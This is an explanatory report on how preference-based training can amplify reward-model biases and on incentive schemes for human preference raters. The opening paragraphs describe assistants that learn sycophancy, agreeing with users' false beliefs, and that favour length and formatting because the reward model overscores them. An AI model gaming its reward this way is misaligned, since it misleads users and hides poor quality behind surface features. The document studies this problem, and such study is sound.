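The assistant's training can enlarge the reward model's errors further. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is its score and λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. An extra score of Δr therefore multiplies an answer's odds by

e^(Δr/λ)

Suppose the assistant would otherwise be equally likely to write a long or a short answer of equal quality, and the reward model adds the 0.79 for length. The assistant will then write the longer answer 69% of the time with λ = 1 and 96% of the time with λ = 0.25. The 3-point shift in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, from 50% to 53%, adds only 0.12 to the favored answer's score. With λ = 1, the assistant will still give that answer 53% of the time, but with λ = 0.1 it will do so 77% of the time.

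In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens. They studied sycophancy, in which an assistant agrees with a user's false belief. Training makes a behavior more common if answers that show it are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers the assistant could already give. When training optimizes only weakly for the score, the condition is that such answers score higher on average. Training can therefore make answers shorter even when the reward model gives long answers a bonus, because the assistant's long answers may tend to be bad and their lower quality scores can outweigh the bonus.

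To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a user's mistaken view. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. The researchers then generated several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chosen one more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This result supports the theory's prediction about the direction of change. The theory is a weaker guide to the size of the change, because it assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization.

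Zhang and colleagues found that full training runs amplified the bias toward formatting. Their assistant used more bold text and lists after DPO, even with a reward model trained on the data without formatted answers. Methods that repeatedly score the assistant's newest answers increased the bias more. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the assistant was about as biased as after a single pass through 60,000, and later rounds made it more biased. These methods give the assistant repeated chances to learn which features the reward model scores too highly, and adding a list is easier than improving the content.

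### From a timer to a deployed model

No published study has traced labeling errors from a known time limit or pay scheme to the behavior of a deployed assistant. The experiments above used labels that researchers corrupted themselves, or existing labels without examining the conditions the raters worked under. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure may push raters toward superficial features, and suggest pay that doesn't penalize careful deliberation, but they didn't vary time pressure or pay. Wen and colleagues set a time limit for the people who judged the finished model, but not for those whose labels trained it.

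It is unlikely that anyone could infer raters' working conditions from an assistant's behavior. Liu and colleagues note that companies pool each rater's labels with other raters' and often with AI-generated data, which makes it nearly impossible to assess one rater from the final model. A time limit on all of a vendor's raters would have a larger effect, but an assistant that favors long answers might have learned to do so from hurried raters, from unhurried raters who like detail, or from an AI judge.

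Working forward is more practical. A developer could run the previously proposed randomized test of three-minute and twelve-minute limits on 10,000 ordinary pairs, collecting one label per pair under each limit. Training a reward model on each set of labels would show how much of the length bonus comes from the time limit. Training a small assistant with each reward model would show how much of that effect carries over to the assistant's answers. At $15 an hour, the labels would cost at most $37,500.

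## Higher pay and bonuses when answers can be checked

A vendor can pay extra for accurate labels only if it can tell which labels are right. With preference labels, it can do this only for golden questions and for pairs in which one answer contains a known error. Much of the evidence on such bonuses comes from Ho and colleagues, who tested them on Mechanical Turk using tasks with correct answers.

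### An extra dollar for proofreading

In the first experiment, 1,000 people earned $0.50 each for proofreading an article of 500 to 700 words that contained 20 planted spelling mistakes. After accepting the job, each person randomly received one of three offers. Some heard nothing about a bonus, some were promised an extra $1 unconditionally, and some could earn the $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. People in each bonus group found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than people with no bonus.

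The accuracy bonus was cheaper, with total pay averaging $0.97 per person instead of $1.50. Base pay was $0.50, so only about 47% of people can have earned the bonus. The saving came from those who missed the target, some of whom had presumably tried harder without earning more.

The effect of the unconditional dollar is surprising, because higher pay led people to do more work but not better work in Mason and Watts's experiments. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers fear, as some of the planet hunters did, that their work will be rejected without pay, and often don't know how good it has to be to be accepted. Ordinary pay therefore already depends partly on performance, at least in the worker's mind, and someone with $1.50 at stake has more reason to be careful than someone with $0.50.

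To test this idea, the researchers told half of the workers that they would be paid if they found a single mistake, and they put an mistake in the first few lines. This guarantee lowered the number of mistakes found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among workers with the unconditional dollar bonus. It made no significant difference among workers with the accuracy bonus.

Fear of rejection is probably only part of the explanation. The guarantee also set a very low standard, so people may have looked less hard because the employer seemed to expect little. The reported differences also imply that the unconditional dollar raised the count by about 1.5 even among people with guaranteed pay, who had no rejection to fear. They may have worked harder out of gratitude. In a later task, a surprise bonus worked no better than the same total pay announced in advance, but that doesn't rule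 out gratitude, because people may be just as grateful to an employer who offers good pay from the start.

Raters who can lose their jobs over poor work have a similar reason to be careful. The proofreading results suggest that a vendor could guarantee their base pay without losing quality if it also offered a bonus for accuracy.

### How large the bonus and how high the standard

In further proofreading experiments, a 5-cent bonus made little difference. Bonuses of 50 cents and $1 both helped, but $1 helped only slightly more than 50 cents.

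The $1 bonus had similar estimated effects whether people had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found. They spotted 1.1 and 1.2 more mistakes, respectively, than people with no bonus, although the difference at 25% could be due to chance. Requiring 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

The wording of the bonus target also mattered. There were 20 mistakes to find, so a target of 25% was practically the same as a target of five. Yet people with the 25% target found 1.9 more mistakes than people with the target of five, who did slightly worse than those offered no bonus. Workers didn't know how many mistakes there were, so those with a percentage target couldn't tell when they had found enough. A vendor could use the same uncertainty to keep raters careful, but this would also make raters' income harder to predict.

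### Tasks on which more effort helps

Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks: proofreading, finding differences between pairs of images, copying out handwritten text, and transcribing short recordings of speakers with heavy accents.

| Task | Link between time and quality | Effect of a $1 accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 0.42 more mistakes found per extra minute | Better work |
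| Comparing images | 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute | Better work |
| Copying handwriting | None detected | No clear effect |
| Transcribing speech | None detected | No clear effect |

The bonus helped only on the two tasks where more effort produces better work. It didn't help people copying handwriting, who got 95.2% of the words right without it and so had little room to improve. It also didn't help people transcribing speech, who got only 75.4% right, but trying harder may not help a listener make out a word in an unfamiliar accent.

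The researchers recommend a simple test before offering a bonus. An employer pays a small group a fixed amount and plots each person's time against the quality of their work. If people who take longer don't do better, a bonus is unlikely to help.

This test can mislead because it compares different people, and the fastest may also be the most skilled. *The Importance of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation for Measuring IQ* (2013) separates how much extra time improves a person's answers from how much time the person chooses to spend. In that experiment, payments made people spend longer on the questions, which improved their performance. A vendor could measure the benefit of time more reliably by assigning time limits at random.

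Extra effort improves some judgments about AI answers, but perhaps not others. A rater who spends five more minutes on the student loan answers can look up the tax rule and catch the false claim. If both answers are correct and one is just warmer in tone, the rater may know after a minute which they prefer, and more thought may not change the choice.

The randomized test of three-minute and twelve-minute limits proposed earlier could include both pairs with a planted false claim and pairs where the choice is a close matter of taste. For pairs with a false claim, the vendor would count how often each group chose the correct answer. Matters of taste have no correct answer, so the vendor would repeat those pairs later and measure how often labelers made the same choice again. If the extra time improved accuracy but not consistency, an accuracy bonus would be worth paying only for checking claims.

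### Why other experiments disagree

The size of the bonus explains some of the conflicting results. Shaw and colleagues (2011) found little benefit from accuracy bonuses, but they offered only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) offered 4 to 32 cents on top of a base payment of 1 cent. People did two tasks in a row, either clicking a button as often as they could or finding five differences between two pictures. When the bonus was the same for both tasks, its size made no difference. Ho and colleagues point out that even 4 cents may have been enough to get people's full effort, and that the experiment had no group without a bonus.

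Changing the bonus did affect the work. Between the first pair of pictures and the second, people whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 0.3 differences more than people who stayed at 4 cents. Those whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents did 0.76 differences worse than people who stayed at 32 cents. Yin and colleagues suggest that the first bonus anchors what people consider fair, and that they put in less effort when pay falls below it. This fits Mason and Watts's anchoring explanation.

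The effect may be weaker in ordinary work. Yin and colleagues excluded the people who couldn't say correctly whether the bonus had changed, about a fifth of those recruited, and measured only the next few minutes. Still, the result suggests that a pay cut like the one at Mercor could reduce effort even if the new rate would seem fair to a newcomer.

In *CRACKS* (2024), people labeled geological faults in 400 images. They earned 12 cents per image at first, and the rate rose by a cent after every ten images over the last 160. The project had no group on a fixed rate, so we can't tell whether the rising rate improved the labels. If a vendor did the same, returning to the starting rate at the end of each project would feel like a pay cut.

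The type of task explains other differences. In 2011, Christopher Harris had people judge how well résumés fitted a job. Bonuses for accuracy improved the judgments and made people spend longer, according to Ho and colleagues. Judging résumés is closer to preference labeling than proofreading is, because it involves weighing a text's merits. But accuracy meant agreeing with one hiring expert, so people may have learned to predict the expert's taste.

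*An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues, 2011) found that higher pay did not improve quality, but people did better work when they thought they were helping others. Pay in that study didn't depend on accuracy. Ho and colleagues also suspect the task was easy enough for people to do well even at low pay.

Even a very large bonus can fail to improve answers if people don't know how to do better. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people often get wrong. Some could earn up to $1.30 and others up to $130, which was more than a typical student's monthly income. The larger bonus made students take about 40% longer, but they did significantly better on only one of six tasks. Anchors still influenced their answers, so a bonus may not stop raters' earlier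 judgments from affecting later ones.

*Behavioral economics enhancers* (Yechiam, 2024) reports that incentives have had a small benefit across many studies of cognitive performance. Researchers who hire online workers seldom check whether their bonuses help. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI. Of these, 52 offered bonuses, usually without explaining how the researchers chose the amount, and only 12 of the 97 discussed how pay might have affected the results.

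### Clear instructions

Better instructions can improve accuracy more cheaply than a bonus. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people label 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible to wheelchair users or not. One group read only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. A second group got exact rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail, and a third got incomplete rules. Half of the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 base pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

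People with exact rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for those given the general standard. The bonus raised accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1%, although people offered it spent 27% longer on each image. Someone who is right 80% of the time would earn the bonus about two times in three, so it cost roughly £2 per person for two more correct labels. Each additional correct label therefore cost about £1, compared with an average of 4.5 pence per label.

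The comparison favors people who had read the rules, because the researchers used the same rules to decide which labels were correct. Someone who had read only the general standard could lose marks over a missing handrail without knowing that handrails mattered.

The bonus significantly improved accuracy only among people with exact rules. This was also the only group in which taking longer was associated with higher accuracy. Extra effort may help more when guidelines are clear, because people have to know what to look for. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025), in *Better pay, clearer guidance*, argue that AI developers have an economic incentive to invest in both pay and instructions, and the experiment suggests that developers should start with the instructions.

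Exact rules suit some parts of preference labeling better than others. A developer can reasonably tell raters that a false claim about tax matters more than good formatting. But if it told them to rate shorter answers higher, their labels would agree without showing which answers they actually prefer.

### When a bonus outweighs the gain from skimming

Ho and colleagues model a worker who weighs the expected pay for each level of quality against the effort required. We can use the same reasoning to work out how large a bonus for preference labels would have to be to make careful work worthwhile. Suppose raters earn $3 per comparison, which takes 12 minutes to judge carefully or 4 minutes to skim, and could earn $15 an hour elsewhere. Skimming saves them eight minutes, worth $2. Suppose also that raters get 85% of the golden questions right when they judge carefully and 65% when they skim.

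The vendor offers a bonus of B dollars for every comparison in a pay period if the rater gets at least 80% of that period's golden questions right. Careful work pays better if

B × (careful rater's chance of the bonus − skimming rater's chance) > $2

| Golden questions in the period | Careful rater's chance | Skimming rater's chance | Bonus needed per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (4 correct needed) | 84% | 43% | $4.92 |
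| 10 (8 correct needed) | 82% | 26% | $3.58 |
| 20 (16 correct needed) | 83% | 12% | $2.81 |

More golden questions allow a smaller bonus because a rater who skims is less likely to pass by luck. Even with 20 golden questions, the bonus has to be almost as large as the base pay, and a careful rater would average about $27 an hour.

The bonus has to be much larger if raters can use the time they save by skimming to do more comparisons. A rater who skims completes fifteen an hour instead of five, so with 20 golden questions the vendor would need to offer more than $12 per comparison. No fixed payment per correct answer would encourage careful work, because a rater who skims gets about ten right in an hour and a careful one only four.

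Accuracy bonuses work better with hourly pay than with pay per task. Hourly raters don't earn more by skimming, so even a modest weekly bonus for reaching 80% accuracy makes careful work pay better. The bonus still has to be large enough to seem worth the effort.

### Side effects of bonuses

Raters may save their effort for the items the vendor checks. If one comparison in twenty is a golden question and raters can recognize these questions, they can judge them carefully, skim the rest and average 4.4 minutes per comparison. They would earn the bonus as often as someone who judged everything carefully. This is one reason Liu and colleagues want golden questions to look like ordinary items. Even well-disguised questions can distort the work if they test only one thing. For example, raters who earn a bonus for catching false claims have less reason to notice that an answer is rude or ignores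 part of the prompt.

A very small bonus may be worse than none. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that people offered a little money for their performance did worse than people offered none, although larger payments improved performance among those who were paid. One of its experiments used 50 questions from IQ tests. According to figures quoted by Decision Science News, the median student got 24 right at the lowest rate and 37 at a rate ten times higher, a difference of 13. The upper and lower quartiles at that higher rate were also 13 apart, at 41 and 28, so choosing the right people can matter as much as raising their pay.

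A common explanation is that a token payment reduces goodwill because it makes people treat a favor as a badly paid job. Raters already work for money, so they may have less goodwill to lose. The 5-cent bonus for proofreading was ineffective, but it didn't clearly make the work worse.

Bonuses also make raters' income less certain. In the example with 20 golden questions, a careful rater misses the bonus about one time in six through bad luck. If the pay period is a 29-hour week, the rater earns about $840 with the bonus and $435 without it. Laux and colleagues warn that such pay can hurt low performers and that companies have used it to cut labor costs. A vendor could reduce the risk by paying part of the bonus to raters who come close to the target.

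A reward for speed can cancel a reward for accuracy. Suppose the vendor in the example also pays 50 cents for each comparison finished within six minutes. Skimming is then worth $2.50 instead of $2, and the accuracy bonus has to rise from $2.81 to $3.51 to offset this. A productivity target can have the same effect without a speed bonus, because a rater who loses the job for being slow also loses the accuracy bonus.

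## Bonuses when there is no right answer

If 80% of careful raters prefer answer 1, the other 20% will choose answer 2. A bonus for the "correct" answer would penalize those raters for giving their honest opinion. To reward care, a vendor has to pay raters for something else, such as matching a known answer on a few selected pairs, repeating their own earlier labels or agreeing with other raters. Raters can earn any of these bonuses without reading closely, although some schemes make this harder than others.

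### Golden questions

In an experiment on Prolific, Liu, Cai and colleagues asked 90 raters to choose the safer answer in each of nine pairs, mostly answers to prompts about harmful or illegal acts. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and raters who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The researchers warned raters in the task description that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked like the other questions.

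The researchers chose the golden questions by running a reward model on an existing set of safety preferences and taking the two pairs for which its predictions were most certain. A second reward model gave the preferred answer a probability above 99.99% in both pairs. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy on them. Half of the raters saw the golden questions in their ordinary form, and the rest saw them with an added instruction to select a particular response.

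| Form of the golden questions | Accuracy on other pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy on other pairs, raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap between the two groups was 11 percentage points with the ordinary golden questions and 7 with the instructed ones. With 45 raters per version and seven other pairs each, that four-point difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more accurate, because all 90 raters could earn it. Measuring that would require another group that received the same average pay with no conditions attached.

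The bonus may have been too small to change much. In the careful-share model, a rater who is always careful gets each golden question right 98% of the time and both right 96% of the time. A rater who guesses on three comparisons in ten gets both right 70% of the time. Always being careful therefore raises the expected bonus by about 13% of the base payment. If a careful judgment takes 12 minutes and a guess takes 4, guessing on three in ten saves 20% of the working time, which is worth more than the extra bonus.

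Using a reward model to pick golden questions can also build the model's biases into the bonus. If the model has learned to score longer answers higher, the longer answer will be better in most of the pairs where its predictions are most confident, and a rater who always picks the longer answer will earn the bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts screen the model's choices. The experts could also make sure that the shorter answer is better in half of the golden questions.

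*Users as Annotators* (2025) checks users' attention without known answers by having them compare answers from two models, one known to be better. A user who tends to prefer the better model's answers is probably paying attention. The method uses this to filter and weight labels from unvetted users, not to pay them. Bonuses based on it would be noisy. If the better model gives the better answer to 80% of prompts, and careful raters choose the better answer 80% of the time, a careful rater will prefer the better model's answer 68% of the time, compared with 50% for someone guessing. Raters could also learn to recognize the better model by the layout or length of its answers.

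### Repeated comparisons

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose measuring care with hidden repeats, the pairs that a rater unknowingly judges twice. In their model, a guess matches the earlier label half the time, and a careful judgment matches it with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ measures how unstable careful judgments are. A rater with careful share η repeats a label with probability

½ + ½(1 − δ)η

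The chance of agreeing with an expert has the same form:

½ + ½c̄η

Here c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), where p is the chance that a careful rater prefers answer 1 and pₑ is the chance that the expert does. A check reveals more about care when the number multiplying η is larger, so repeated pairs work better than expert checks when 1 − δ is larger than c̄.

If the rater and the expert each have an 80% chance of preferring answer 1, c̄ is 0.36. If careful raters repeat nine labels out of ten, 1 − δ is 0.8, and repeated pairs are clearly better. On very clear pairs, where the rater and the expert each have a 98% chance of preferring answer 1, c̄ rises to 0.92 and the expert check is better. In calculations with four preference datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that repeated pairs had the largest advantage on the dataset where opinion was most evenly divided.

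Their main calculations of what this is worth to a company set δ at 0.02, which means careful raters repeat 99% of their labels. They report a similar pattern for other values, but real raters may be far less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices after three days. If these people were careful throughout, 1 − δ was 0.36, no better than the expert check on the 80% pairs. A shorter delay would raise the repeat rate, but partly because raters would remember what they had clicked.

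The method is bad at detecting raters who follow a simple rule, because in the model every careless label is a coin flip. With δ at 0.2, the formula gives a rater who always chooses the longer answer a careful share of 125%. That figure is impossible, so it might make the vendor suspicious. But a rater who picks the longer answer nine times out of ten and guesses otherwise will repeat about 90% of labels, the same as a fully careful rater. Swapping the two answers' positions on the repeat catches raters who always click on the left, but not those who choose by length.

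A bonus for consistency also gives raters a reason to keep notes, or to ask a chatbot that will probably give the same answer twice. It even discourages learning, because a rater who has since discovered that the answer about student loans contains a false tax claim loses money by correcting the earlier label. A vendor that uses repeated pairs should also use golden questions in which the shorter answer is better, because these would expose the rater who goes by length.

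### An all-or-nothing bonus or steadily rising pay

Once a vendor can measure care, it has to decide how pay should depend on the measurement. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared a binary contract, which pays a fixed bonus to raters who pass a set number of checks, with a linear contract, which pays the same amount for every check passed. For each contract they calculated the shortfall, which is how much worse off the company is than in an ideal where it can observe η directly and pays just enough for the level of care it wants.

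A careful rater will sometimes fail checks through bad luck, and people who dislike uncertain income want higher average pay to compensate. For small risks, the extra pay is roughly proportional to the variance of the rater's income.

For a linear contract, the calculation is short. Let c be the number multiplying η, so that a rater passes each check with probability (1 + cη)/2. Pay is β times the share of n checks passed. A small increase in η raises expected pay at the rate βc/2, and the rater stops taking more care when this equals the cost of the extra effort, e. The company therefore has to set β = 2e/c. The variance of pay is then

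β²(1 − c²η²)/(4n) = e²/(I·n), where I = c²/(1 − c²η²)

I is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much information one observation provides about an unknown quantity. At η = 0.7, it is about 0.93 for a repeated pair with c = 0.8 and 0.14 for an expert check with c = 0.36, so one repeated pair provides almost seven times as much information as one expert check. The shortfall is proportional to 1/(I·n), so four times as many checks reduce it to a quarter.

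With a binary contract, more checks also let the rater aim closer to the pass mark. Suppose the bonus is B, and the rater's expected result is z standard errors above the mark. Taking slightly more care raises the chance of passing at the rate φ(z)√(I·n), where φ is the height of the normal bell curve. The rater stops when

B·φ(z)·√(I·n) = e

As n grows, φ(z) must shrink in proportion to 1/√(I·n), which happens when z is roughly √(log n). The chance of missing the bonus is about φ(z)/z, so both this chance and the shortfall fall only in proportion to 1/√(I·n·log n). The table shows how much of the shortfall at 25 checks remains as the number of checks grows. The figures are approximate because the formulas describe large numbers of checks.

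| Checks per rater | Linear contract | Binary contract |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 25% | 42% |
| 400 | 6% | 18% |

The difference matters less with few checks. Suppose a rater earns $435 a week plus $100 for matching at least 17 of 20 earlier labels. A careful rater who repeats 90% of labels earns the bonus 87% of the time, and the standard deviation of weekly pay is $34. Paying about $18 per match instead gives this rater the same incentive to take slightly more care and lowers the standard deviation to $24. But to keep this rater's average pay the same, the vendor would have to cut the fixed weekly wage to about $198, so more of every rater's pay would depend on matches. A rater who guessed every label would average $378, less than the original fixed wage of $435.

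These results assume that raters dislike risk in their pay and can adjust their care by tiny amounts. If raters care only about their average pay, random variation in it costs the company nothing, and a linear contract reaches the ideal with any number of checks. If raters can choose only between a few distinct levels of care, such as reading everything or skimming, the shortfall of a binary contract falls exponentially with n, much faster than either rate in the table. Raters probably make both kinds of choice, since they can skip one more paragraph but either look up the tax rule or don't.

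The theory also assumes that the checks are independent and that careless raters guess. Under these assumptions, no contract can reduce the shortfall faster than 1/(I·n). However, a linear contract pays someone who follows a simple rule just as reliably as someone who reads. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the shortfalls from assumed preferences about money and effort, and did not test the contracts on paid raters.

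### Paying raters to agree

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their labels relate to other people's. In the original version, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, each label changes a forecast of what a colleague will say. Suppose the vendor knows that two careful raters agree 68% of the time. When one rater chooses answer 1, the vendor forecasts a 68% chance that a colleague will choose it too, and pays the rater $1 minus the squared error of the forecast. An honest label earns 78 cents on average, and the opposite label earns 65 cents.

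The vendor has to know the 68% in advance, and raters can earn more by not reading at all. Two raters who both click on the left every time always agree, and each earns 90 cents. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed correcting for this by subtracting the agreement that the two raters' habits on other items would produce.

For example, suppose one rater picks the left answer in 60% of other comparisons and a colleague does so in 70%. If their picks were unrelated, they would agree 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the time. A match on the current comparison therefore scores 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, and a mismatch scores −0.54. The next table gives average scores when the software places answers on the left or right at random and 80% of careful people prefer the same answer.

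| Behavior of the two raters | Agreement | Agreement expected anyway | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| One judges carefully, the other guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always click on the left | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both always choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under their scheme, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to do something else. In their model, this equilibrium also pays everyone at least as much as any other. The vendor doesn't need to know how often careful raters agree. But the reward for care depends on how often colleagues are careful too. If a careful judgment takes $2 worth of extra effort, each point has to be worth at least $11 when colleagues are always careful, and at least $22 when they guess half the time.

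### Coordinating on surface cues

The last row of the table describes the most serious problem for these schemes. Dasgupta and Ghosh assumed that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing about an item. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, pointed out that a glance at an essay reveals its length, formatting and grammatical mistakes. Raters who all judge by such a cue agree more often than careful raters do. The correction doesn't remove this agreement because the longer answer, like the better one, is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

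Gao and colleagues proved that no scheme based only on raters' reports can guarantee that careful work pays best. The labels alone don't show whether raters judged quality or length. Raters can all end up judging length without conspiring, since those in a hurry already tend to look at it. If the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs and all the other raters go by length, a careful rater scores 0.09 on average but could score 0.50 by going by length too.

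Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler method, spot-checking. The vendor compares a small random share of labels with a trusted reviewer's, pays for agreement on those and pays a flat amount for the rest. A rater's pay no longer depends on other raters' labels, so raters gain nothing by coordinating. Gao and colleagues showed that, for a large group of existing peer-prediction schemes, spot-checking alone needs fewer trusted reviews than combining those reviews with peer prediction. They had used spot-checking for three years in a large class where students graded each other's work.

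Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as "very wasteful of effort" at the necessary scale, and they have a point about preference labels. Suppose a reviewer checks 5% of comparisons and careful work takes $2 worth of extra effort per comparison. On pairs where 98% of careful people choose the same answer, the reward for matching the reviewer must exceed $87 to make careful work pay better than guessing. On pairs where only 80% do, it must exceed $222, because even careful raters often differ from the reviewer.

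A developer that can identify the surface cue can correct for it instead. Zhang, Pang and colleagues corrected for raters who copy a chatbot by measuring agreement separately among pairs that the chatbot labels the same way. The same method should work for length. Among pairs with the longer answer on the left, raters who always pick the longer answer always click left, so their expected agreement is 100% and their score is zero. Two careful raters would still score about 0.16 if the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs.

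Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that the ordinary correction for blind agreement ranked a real rater above a simulated cheat 70% of the time on the MultiPref comparisons, compared with 65% for simple agreement and 85% for their own method. A developer can save money by having the chatbot label only some of the pairs, and their method usually still beat the ordinary correction when it labelled half. The researchers used the scores to detect cheats in existing data, so the test can't show how real raters would respond if their pay depended on the scores.

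### Minority opinions and the Bayesian truth serum

Paying for agreement also penalizes honest raters with unusual tastes. On a pair where 80% of people prefer answer 1, a rater who honestly chooses answer 2 matches a random colleague 20% of the time. Choosing answer 1 would raise this to 80%, so at $1 per match, answering honestly costs the rater an average of 60 cents. If half of the minority switches to answer 1, the vendor would see agreement improve even though the labels had become less honest. The recorded preference for answer 1 would rise from 80% to 90%, and the gap a reward model learns between the two answers' scores would rise from 1.39 to 2.20.

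Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version of peer prediction for comparisons. It needs at least three answers to the same prompt. Suppose one rater prefers A to B. If that judgment reflects quality, A is probably strong and B is probably weak, so a third answer, C, should beat B more often than it beats A. The rater's score therefore depends on a second rater's choice between C and B and a third rater's choice between C and A. The first rater earns 2 points if C beats B but loses to A, loses 2 points if both results are reversed, and otherwise earns nothing. Choosing B over A would swap the gains and losses.

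Chen, Feng and Yu tested the scheme on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi, using 249 people of similar age and background so that their tastes would be fairly alike. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive average payment with their real rankings, compared with about half when everyone answered at random. Further tests on less similar groups also gave encouraging results. The researchers consider it reasonable to assume shared standards for the quality of AI answers, but warn that the scheme may fail where opinions are polarized. A rater could then earn more by reporting the other group's preference. Raters who judged answers by length would also earn well, because lengths form a consistent ranking too.

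The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, can reward a minority opinion. Raters give their own answer and also predict what share of other raters will give each answer. Part of their pay depends on how accurate the prediction is. The rest depends on whether their own answer is more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share / average predicted share)

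The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of raters prefer the plain answer about student loans, but the average prediction was 20%. With natural logarithms, raters who chose it score log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. If the average prediction for the other answer was 80%, raters who chose that answer score log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. The minority earns more because its answer was more common than raters predicted.

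Raters earn more under this scheme by answering honestly if they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Raters who prefer the plain answer will then give a higher estimate of how many people prefer it than raters who don't. The average prediction includes both groups' estimates, so each rater expects their own answer to be more common than the average prediction.

The guarantee requires a very large number of raters per item, but many preference datasets have one to four labels per pair. A later version works with small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note that raters can earn the highest possible reward under it by blindly agreeing with each other. Making the predictions also takes time, and a rater who is short of time may guess.

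Shaw and colleagues (2011) included the truth serum in the largest comparison of such incentives, in which Mechanical Turk workers answered questions about a website's content under 14 financial and social schemes. Workers in the control group got 2.08 answers right on average. The truth serum raised this by almost half an answer (nearly a quarter), as did threatening to reduce workers' pay if their answers differed from other people's. Most of the other schemes had little effect.

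Both successful schemes made workers think about how others would answer, which may have helped more than the payment formula. Few workers could have calculated what a logarithmic score would earn them. The bonuses were only 3 cents, so the weak results for the other schemes are little evidence of how larger bonuses would work. With so many schemes tested, one or two could also have looked good by chance. Later experiments on peer prediction have had mixed results, and Gao and colleagues cite one in which participants colluded on uninformative answers.

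The website questions had right answers, so a worker who tried to predict the majority was also trying to be correct. With preference labels, the same threat would push a rater who disagrees with the majority to hide their preference. The truth serum is better suited to differences in taste, but no published experiment appears to have used it to pay raters for comparing AI answers.
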